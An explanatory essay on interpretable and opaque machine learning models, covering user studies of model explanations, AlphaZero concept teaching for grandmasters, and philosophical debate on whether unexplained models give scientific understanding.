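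In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Most of them also guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed most accurately, so in that sense they understood it. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box were in theirs, but they followed its predictions no more closely. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

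The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw only a black box, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. Another unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People who had a model estimated it less accurately than people who had none, and seeing the weights made their estimates worse still. The results were much the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten.

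In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and then had a chance to revise them. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the transparent two-fact model and the opaque eight-fact one. Telling people that the opaque model's predictions came from a human expert made no difference either. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected the unusual prices as well as the others did, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each flat.

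The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the flats. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't, as before, but the difference disappeared when people were warned.

The participants were members of the public who received a fixed fee and had only a few minutes' practice, so a professional valuer might make better use of the weights. The weights did help the researchers, who used the weight for bathrooms to work out where the model would fail and designed the unusual flats accordingly. This suggests, as did the experience of Rudin's engineers, that a readable model is more useful for finding the model's faults than for judging one case after another.

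### Good reasons for wrong answers

Earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. In such a case, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy, though using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

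Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI got about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions right. People judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

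Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase one of the researchers had picked out. For the LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When LIME's highlights for the AI's answer were added, people were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve people's results on the other two tasks either.

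On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not change. Suppose the AI is right about 84 reviews out of 100. Without explanations, people might accept 80 of its correct answers and fix 9 of its 16 mistakes, for a total of 89 right answers. With explanations, they might accept 82 correct answers but fix only 7 mistakes, again for a total of 89. On the book reviews, explanations did help people when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

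An explanation that gives only the evidence for an answer makes it easy to overlook the evidence against it. For example, someone who sees the praise highlighted at the start of a review may stop reading before the complaint at the end. Bansal and colleagues therefore showed people the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI could help them only if they also found the right answer themselves.

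People still felt that explanations helped. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the researchers' own explanations in this format rated the AI's help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The difference was 16 percentage points for the book reviews and 18 for the LSAT questions. A company that judged explanations by whether users said they liked them could easily conclude that the explanations improved decisions.

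The researchers wrote explanations that argued for an answer without using any information about how the AI had reached it. Results with these explanations therefore show how people respond to plausible arguments, not to faithful explanations. LIME's highlights did come from running the model, but they did not improve decisions either. The written arguments resemble the reasons chatbots give, which may also leave out what led to the answer. Unlike a chatbot's user, however, these participants could not ask a follow-up question or demand evidence.

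Neither study tested people in the position of the refused loan applicant, who doesn't have to decide whether the model is right about her. A better test of her explanation would be whether she could use it to get a loan or to find an error in her records.

### What only the machine knows

The people in Bansal and colleagues' study were about as good at the tasks as the AI. People might learn more from a model that is much better than they are, if they could follow it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said he had thought AlphaGo only calculated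 probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

The engineers' estimate measures how unusual the move was, but doesn't explain why it was good. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Bilodeau's co-authors on the impossibility theorems, wants to teach people the ideas behind such moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, sets out the case. It distinguishes knowledge that machines and people share from knowledge that only people have and knowledge that only machines have. Most interpretability research looks inside models for concepts that people already have, so it can find only the shared knowledge.

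AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network's activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays as well as a grandmaster, and found that its deeper layers matched human concepts less well. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. The deeper layers may use ideas that chess players have no name for, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

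Kim's approach draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which covers what learners can't yet do alone but can do with help. If any human can understand AlphaZero's ideas, the best grandmasters are the most likely to.

### How the researchers found new chess ideas

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search records which sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred and which it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that a preferred sequence usually serves some purpose that the rejected one does not, and they looked for signs of that purpose in the network.

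They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its number and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The researchers looked for the list that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible while meeting the condition

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected one. Keeping the sum small sets most of the numbers to zero, so the concept depends on few neurons. A list of all zeros would meet the condition, so in practice the preferred sequence has to score higher by some minimum amount. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

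This method needs no human labels, but most of the concepts it finds are of little use. Players already know some of them, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to a program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in less than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concepts that helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

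They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each list from patterns of activation, once with patterns from AlphaZero's games and once with patterns from games between humans. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

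The researchers expected to find new ideas because activations varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 such directions and the grandmasters' had 7,857, a modest difference of about 5 per cent. An idea missing from human games may also still be familiar to players, since a grandmaster may know a plan but avoid it as too risky in a timed game against a human.

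### Teaching grandmasters with puzzles

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through puzzles, without describing them in words. In one position, a grandmaster made the natural choice of moving a bishop to the square e3, where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move leaves Black's king less well protected. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice with Black's pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

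The four participants were grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

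| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, meaning that chance would typically shift it by about that much. But whole-number changes with those counts and that average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but it is much less certain than the reported figure suggests.

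The cause of the gain is also unclear. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who tried both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters may have improved with practice, or they may have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong and started looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely because players of this level look for unusual ideas all the time. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they controlled for something similar by also training it on random positions. The equivalent test for people would have been to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's play on unrelated positions. They present the study as a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger one.

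The puzzles in the last stage were new, so the grandmasters couldn't have succeeded by remembering particular moves. Their comments suggest that they followed at least some of the reasoning. One called a quiet queen move in another puzzle "not natural" and explained that it stopped a knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance. But this doesn't explain the concept that connects the move with the other puzzles. The researchers were not sure what the puzzles for that concept had in common, although the grandmaster who studied it solved two of four afterwards, compared with none of four before. Perhaps the grandmaster had picked up an idea that nobody could yet put into words, but with only four puzzles, two correct answers could also be luck.

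### Go players since AlphaGo

Go offers a test with many more players. Free programs that play better than any human have been widely available since 2017, along with tools for studying the programs' choices. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025) discusses a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which concluded that experts now play better than before such programs existed. A graph from that research shows the gap between human experts and AI shrinking. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, disagrees with the paper's conclusion and thinks the data suggest that the programs have had very little effect on how well people play.

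Even a clear improvement would not show that players understood the programs' moves, because a player who memorised the openings a program plays most often would play closer to its standard without knowing why those openings were good. Shin and colleagues' title attributes better decisions to greater novelty, but imitation can produce novelty too, since a move copied from a program may never have appeared in a human game before. Better evidence of understanding would come from positions that players can't have memorised, such as those late in a game or after an unexpected reply. Other things about players' training may also have changed in the same years, which weakens the comparison of players before and after 2016.

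Lee Sedol is more optimistic. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), an article in a South Korean financial newspaper, quotes him as saying Go has shown that the more people understand and study AI, the faster their abilities grow. He also called the gap in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo, widely regarded as the best player today, the difference between heaven and earth. Lee is well placed to judge how strong today's players are, but not how much of that strength comes from AI, since Shin might have surpassed him without it.

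### Subjects without puzzles

Kim's reasons for wanting to teach people what models know go beyond games. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. In it, Kim says she wants her young children to become experts in something and to keep their agency and the satisfaction of deep understanding. Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects computers will soon produce solutions physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", though he thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

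Huckins objects that what works for chess may not work elsewhere, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A chess position contains everything a player needs to know, and the rules never change. AlphaZero can supply any number of examples with answers, and a grandmaster who doubts an answer can try other moves on the board and see what goes wrong. A biologist who doubts a model's prediction about a protein may need months in a laboratory to check it, and may not know which facts about the protein mattered.

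Tasks with many known answers are the most similar to chess puzzles. One example is telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which researchers have trained people to do. But Huckins also points out that scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they couldn't fully explain their methods to colleagues. A grandmaster can win games with an idea he can't put into words, but a scientist who relied on one would have trouble giving others a reason to accept the result.

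## Whether an unexplained model can give understanding of its subject

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon even if the model's workings are largely hidden from them, provided they have good evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon. Many philosophers of science doubt that an unexplained model can give such understanding, because simple models seem to help people understand the world by being easy to understand themselves. Sullivan argues that these philosophers draw the wrong lesson from simple models.

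### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan starts with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling built to study why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard with some empty squares. A coin stays put if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. This continues until no coin needs to move. A coin with eight neighbours needs only three of its own kind to stay put, yet the board ends up segregated.

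Schelling's model shows that segregation could arise from mild preferences alone, without any discrimination by institutions. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it gives a possible cause. At first the model could not provide a how-actually explanation, which gives the real cause, because nobody had evidence that such preferences led real people to move. The geographer William Clark supplied limited evidence in the early 1990s.

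Clark's work changed only the evidence connecting the coins' rule with real neighbourhoods. The rule itself stayed the same, and people understood it as well as they had before. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it is the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with a model.

She also argues that much of a model can stay hidden without any loss of understanding. Someone who runs Schelling's model on a computer does not need to know which programming language it uses or where each coin went. A climate scientist whose program needs the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040) does not need to know which of several methods the program uses to calculate it.

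Sullivan accepts that people could not explain anything with Schelling's model if they knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. But she thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained them and can use saliency maps to see roughly which parts of an image matter. The maps are weak support, since some of them barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

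### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque but differ in link uncertainty. One, from 2017, classifies photographs of moles as harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already knew that melanomas look different from harmless moles, and they decide which moles to investigate largely by appearance. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help a doctor understand, and explain to a patient, why a mole needs a biopsy. The developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, so it can help in this way only with patients who have white skin.

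The evidence is weaker for Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that the network's predictions for other diseases rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, which may predict a disease well but don't cause it.

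Link uncertainty is greatest for a network from 2018 that classified white Americans as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it picked out the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. The researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with these hormones. Sullivan also cites research that counts against the theory, and concludes that the network provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

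The comparison supports only half of her argument. If three equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must matter, and the outside evidence is a good candidate. But this doesn't show that opacity doesn't limit understanding. Plants that get the same amount of water may grow to different heights because of the soil, but that doesn't mean water has no effect on their growth.

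The face classifier suggests that knowledge of the model matters. Sullivan reports in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that Wang and Kosinski used saliency maps to find that the network relied on hair and make-up. Without the maps, they might have missed one of the best reasons to doubt that the network had anything to do with the theory.

### Knowing what goes together and knowing why

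Räz and another philosopher, Claus Beisbart, replied that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding, called objectual understanding. People have this kind of understanding of a subject if they grasp how its parts are connected, even if only by correlation. Explanatory understanding means grasping why something is the case. A doctor who learned from Deep Patient that one illness often follows another would have more objectual understanding, but would still not know why anyone gets the second illness.

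Räz and Beisbart also doubt that Sullivan's examples are how-possibly explanations. Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, whereas Schelling's coins show a possible cause of segregation itself.

They also reject the comparison between a network and a program with a few hidden details. Someone who doesn't know how a computer runs Schelling's model still knows the rule the coins follow and can use it to reason about neighbourhoods. With a network, the rule is unknown. A short definition fixes the factorial of every whole number, but no such definition exists for recognising handwritten digits. Nobody could list the right answers instead, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, a number with 237 digits, even if the pictures are black and white and only 28 by 28 pixels.

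Räz and Beisbart deny that link uncertainty can be separated from ignorance of the model. Researchers can't tell whether a network relies on real signs of disease or on accidents in the data until they know what it relies on.

Sullivan accepts that a model explains nothing if people know only its inputs and outputs, and Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque networks can provide some understanding. The two sides still disagree about how much people must know about a network before they can use it to explain why something happens.

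### What explanatory understanding requires

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), sets out an answer. He draws on several theories of understanding to list five conditions for a scientist to understand why something happened:

1. The scientist has an explanation. Depending on the theory, it must contain a law, a cause or a mechanism, or fit many phenomena into one pattern, and it must leave out what is irrelevant.
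2. The explanation is correct, at least in its main points.
3. The scientist accepts it.
4. The scientist can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in other circumstances.
5. The scientist has good grounds for accepting it.

Beisbart applies these conditions to someone who has trained a network and obtained a correct prediction but knows little else about how the network works. One of his examples is a group of 32 networks that predicted global weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, though their developers gave them almost no knowledge of weather. Later networks have beaten conventional models.

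Suppose such a network correctly predicts a storm. Its user can always derive the storm from two premises: the air was in a certain state yesterday, and the network's function correctly turns that state into today's, which contains a storm. But the second premise is just the claim that the network works. A conventional forecast uses equations for the flow of fluids, which apply to many things besides the weather. The network may have learned something equivalent, but its user doesn't know whether it has, and so has no explanation to accept or reason with.

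The user could run the network again with drier air and see whether the storm disappears. Beisbart doubts that this meets the fourth condition, because the user can't draw the conclusion without the machine. With enough practice, users might learn to anticipate the network's forecasts, but he would count that as objectual understanding. The grandmasters who solved AlphaZero's puzzles but couldn't name the idea behind them were in a similar position.

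Sometimes scientists find an explanation inside a network. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the planets, searched for a formula that matched what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", though he considers the result significant. The phrase understates the result, because the law of gravitation was not one of the assumptions. But the researchers could recognise the law only because they had decided in advance what the network's parts stood for.

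Scientists can also learn about causes by running a model several times with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model made of many decision trees on climate data. It reproduced the observed rise in temperature when they included the warming effect of human emissions, but not when they left it out. This is evidence that emissions cause warming if the model tracks the climate accurately and no other cause changes along with emissions. Scientists need prior knowledge of the climate to establish the second condition. Even then, the result doesn't show how emissions cause warming.

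This method supports Sullivan's position more than Beisbart's five conditions might suggest. Beisbart grants that the scientists don't need to know in detail how the model works internally, only to have good reason to believe that it gets certain connections right and omits no relevant cause.

### Are networks like toy models?

Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison between neural networks and toy models such as Schelling's. Schelling invented his rule before there was evidence for it, whereas training fits a network to real cases. Jensen argues that networks find real dependencies, for instance between a pattern in medical records and a later diagnosis, and that people mainly lack knowledge of the causes that produce them. Jensen calls this gap "mechanism uncertainty" and thinks Sullivan overstates how much networks explain.

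Jensen compares networks instead with phenomenological models, which describe what happens without giving the mechanism behind it. A classic example is the formula that Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found in 1885 for the visible light that hydrogen gives off:

wavelength in nanometres = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's light gives 656.2 nanometres for n = 3, which is the red light, and 486.1 nanometres for n = 4, which is the blue-green light. Balmer fitted the formula to measurements, and nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr derived it from his model of the atom in 1913.

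The formula helped Bohr because it gave him an exact pattern to explain. It was also short enough to understand at a glance, whereas a network may spread a pattern over millions of weights. So even if networks are phenomenological models, their opacity makes it harder to build a theory from them.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini make the same comparison in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2025) and argue that building these models depends little on theories of what is being modeled. Sullivan's examples fit this claim, since the developers used roughly the same method for moles and for faces.

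Mechanism uncertainty describes one gap in understanding well, but it doesn't replace link uncertainty, because training connects a network only to the cases in its data. For example, grooming may be linked to sexual orientation among white Americans on dating websites but not elsewhere. A mechanism that explained the pattern on those websites would then still not explain sexual orientation.

### Higher stakes

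In her later paper, Sullivan gives knowledge of the model's workings a larger role. She draws on inductive risk, the idea that scientists should require more evidence for a claim when wrongly accepting it would do more harm. People have long used the belief that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people experience discrimination around the world. Researchers therefore need especially strong outside evidence before accepting that a face classifier reveals anything about the origins of sexual orientation.

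They also need to check more carefully what the classifier relies on. Sullivan says they should use the more reliable method when the stakes are high, even if it takes much more computing power. A rough check may be enough for a network that reads handwritten digits.

This is sensible advice about when to accept a claim, but the stakes may not affect understanding itself. If two scientists have equally good evidence about two equally opaque networks, it would be strange for one to understand less just because a mistake would hurt more people. The stakes fit better into Beisbart's fifth condition, since what counts as good grounds may depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

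### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

Oh and Jin argue that no amount of improvement in a model's accuracy and its explanation's faithfulness is enough by itself to make a description of the model as good as a description of the world.

Their first example is a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the picture and on the markers that show which side of the body is which. The maps were right, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the markers differed along with the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

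The marker was a proxy that correlated with the disease in the data but was not part of it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation lists both the marker and the cloudy areas of the lungs as things the network relies on. To tell which is part of the disease, a person has to know where the pictures came from and what radiologists look for.

Testing at new hospitals exposed this proxy, but another proxy might hold at every hospital. Suppose sick patients always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. One network could then detect the disease from the lungs and another from the position.

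| Patient | Network that uses the lungs | Network that uses the position |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | Infected | Infected |
| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | Not infected | Not infected |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | Infected | Not infected |

Researchers can tell the networks apart only with a case like the third patient, and by assumption no such patient turns up, however many X-rays they collect. They would have to create the case, for example by adding signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray, or find a ward where everyone lies in the same position. To do either, they need to know something about the disease or the hospital that isn't in the model.

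Even a model that is right about every possible case and uses no proxy may work differently from the thing it models. Suppose a program always gives the same sums as a schoolgirl, and a faithful explanation shows that it adds by turning pointers around a circle, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. This would be no reason to think that the girl adds the same way, since she may be carrying digits.

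Researchers can build assumptions about causes into a model so that it must share some of the phenomenon's structure, as Lemos and colleagues did with forces. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the world correctly. But the reason to believe that part of the description is then the assumptions, which came from outside the model.

The argument is sound, and it also applies to interpretable models. Even SCHUFA's points table, which is fully readable, doesn't show why recent movers repay less reliably.

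### Trusting a result without understanding it

People often need to know only whether a prediction is likely to be right. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss how to judge this for computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to check. They compare the problem to establishing a statement about all whole numbers, which mathematicians can do by other methods even though nobody can check every number.

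Their answer is computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe a computer's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of whether the program calculates correctly and matches observations, tests of whether its results hold up when researchers vary the model, the program's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended the view to algorithms in general.

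The comparison with mathematics is limited because a proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them, while a model's good track record only makes its next result likely to be right.

London, one of the philosophers who think opaque models pose no special problem, makes a similar case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. London argues that careful tests of accuracy can justify using an opaque diagnostic system in the same way.

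But a drug trial measures what the drug does by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who don't. A network's accuracy on old records is weaker evidence that using it will help patients. A trial in which some doctors used the network and others did not would be closer to a drug trial. Differences between hospitals also affect how well a network works more than they affect how well aspirin works, as the COVID-19 networks showed.

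A good average can also hide rare but serious errors. Humphreys has argued that even if a face-recognition program nearly always identified the right suspect, one wrong identification could be serious enough for people to stop calling it reliable. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the program's answer before the police act on it.

Even fully justified trust doesn't amount to understanding, as the doctors who prescribed aspirin would have admitted.

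### Black holes and asteroids

Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers should trust opaque methods for making pictures of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but there are so few of them that many pictures fit the same data. Imaging programs select among these pictures by adding assumptions, such as that the picture should be smooth. The work is slow. For example, a picture published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed it up, but nobody can check the result by looking at a black hole up close.

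A search for asteroids was an easier case. A group of 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a network on the volunteers' answers and ran it on the full archive. It found 2,487 more possible trails, of which the researchers confirmed 1,701. They didn't need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could look at each picture themselves.

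Based on such cases, Doboszewski and Elder recommend training on varied data, tracking possible biases, and testing the method under conditions that astronomers have already studied in other ways. If this goes well, they think astronomers can trust an opaque method to monitor the same black holes at about the same level of detail. They would trust its results under new conditions only if independent methods agreed.

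The last requirement matters because a good track record may not carry over to new data. In one study, researchers trained a network on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate how much matter a universe contains from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. But networks trained on galaxies from either of two simulation programs failed on galaxies from the other, and the researchers could not easily tell why because the networks were opaque.

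Independent methods can also show which parts of a result to trust. Different imaging programs all mostly produced images of a ring around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The bright spots on the ring appeared in different places depending on the program, so astronomers trust the ring but not the spots.

A method called PRIMO produced a picture of another black hole, in the galaxy M87, that was twice as sharp as the original. It had learned from about 30,000 simulated pictures which fine details usually accompany the coarser features. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail, because no independent method can yet check it. They object mainly to PRIMO's dependence on simulations that could be wrong, rather than to its opacity, since it is fairly transparent as machine learning goes. No simulation of the black hole in our own galaxy has matched all eleven observations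 that astronomers used as tests.

### Suggesting an explanation and being one

An opaque model can also be useful to scientists who don't trust it. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people assess the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, so it doesn't matter that the daydream was unreliable.

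Beisbart cites the philosopher Eamon Duede for the distinction between discovery and justification. He considers it uncontroversial that networks are useful for discovery, but has doubts about their use for justification. If Deep Patient predicted a disease from an unexpected combination of earlier complaints, researchers could follow new patients for several years to see whether the connection held, and then look for its cause. Sullivan recommends this kind of research for reducing link uncertainty. If the research succeeded, the evidence would come from the new patients, so the network's opacity would not weaken that evidence.

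Sullivan thinks a model can still explain things after research has established the link between the model and its subject. This is plausible for Schelling's coins, because anyone can use them to see how mild preferences lead to segregation. It is harder to see what Deep Patient would add once researchers had found the cause of a disease. It could still identify patients at risk, but doctors would explain the disease by its cause, without mentioning the network.

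Opacity is a problem even in discovery, because researchers have to extract the idea from the network. Misleading attribution scores can lead them to test the wrong idea. If each laboratory test takes six months and one suggestion in ten is right, a team that tests them one at a time will need five years on average to find a good one. Oh and Jin add that a feature in a faithful explanation becomes a serious hypothesis about the world only if scientists also have a theory that makes it plausible, similar findings elsewhere, or a way to test it. Otherwise, they would have to take the marker on the X-ray as seriously as the lungs.

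If a lender's network gives recent movers a higher risk, its accuracy can't show that moving makes people default, so she shouldn't take the network as the explanation. But she could take it as a suggestion. She might suspect that recent movers pay higher rents, and compare them with other borrowers who pay the same rent. If the two groups repaid equally well, she would have evidence that rent matters more than the move itself, without needing to explain the network.

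## What scientists learned from models they could not explain

Like the lender, researchers in several sciences have had models that predicted well but that they could not explain. Some found a testable idea in their model, as she might with the rents, while others still have only the predictions.

### Sex in photographs of the eye

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million of these photographs, and it distinguished men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. Doctors had not known that the photographs showed a patient's sex. Heat maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 per cent of the samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. The maps did not show how the discs or vessels differed between men and women.

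Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. A replication soon followed in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, where a network trained on 84,743 British photographs reached an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on photographs from an eye hospital, mostly because it did badly on eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision.

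Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used a network of this kind to generate hypotheses. Their network was much weaker, with an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. They made saliency maps with a method that includes guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when they randomised a network's weights. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues also altered photographs step by step until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became more prominent.

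The researchers used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences, for example that the vessels in men's eyes have more branches. They measured all 14 in 100 photographs not used in training and found nine of the expected differences. They then measured those nine in 400 more photographs and found five of them again. In men's eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

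The second round of measurements was necessary. In the first 100 photographs, men averaged 44 more branching points than women, but in the next 400 they averaged only 17 more, 349 against 333. Individuals vary by about 55 points, so a randomly chosen man will have more branching points than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time.

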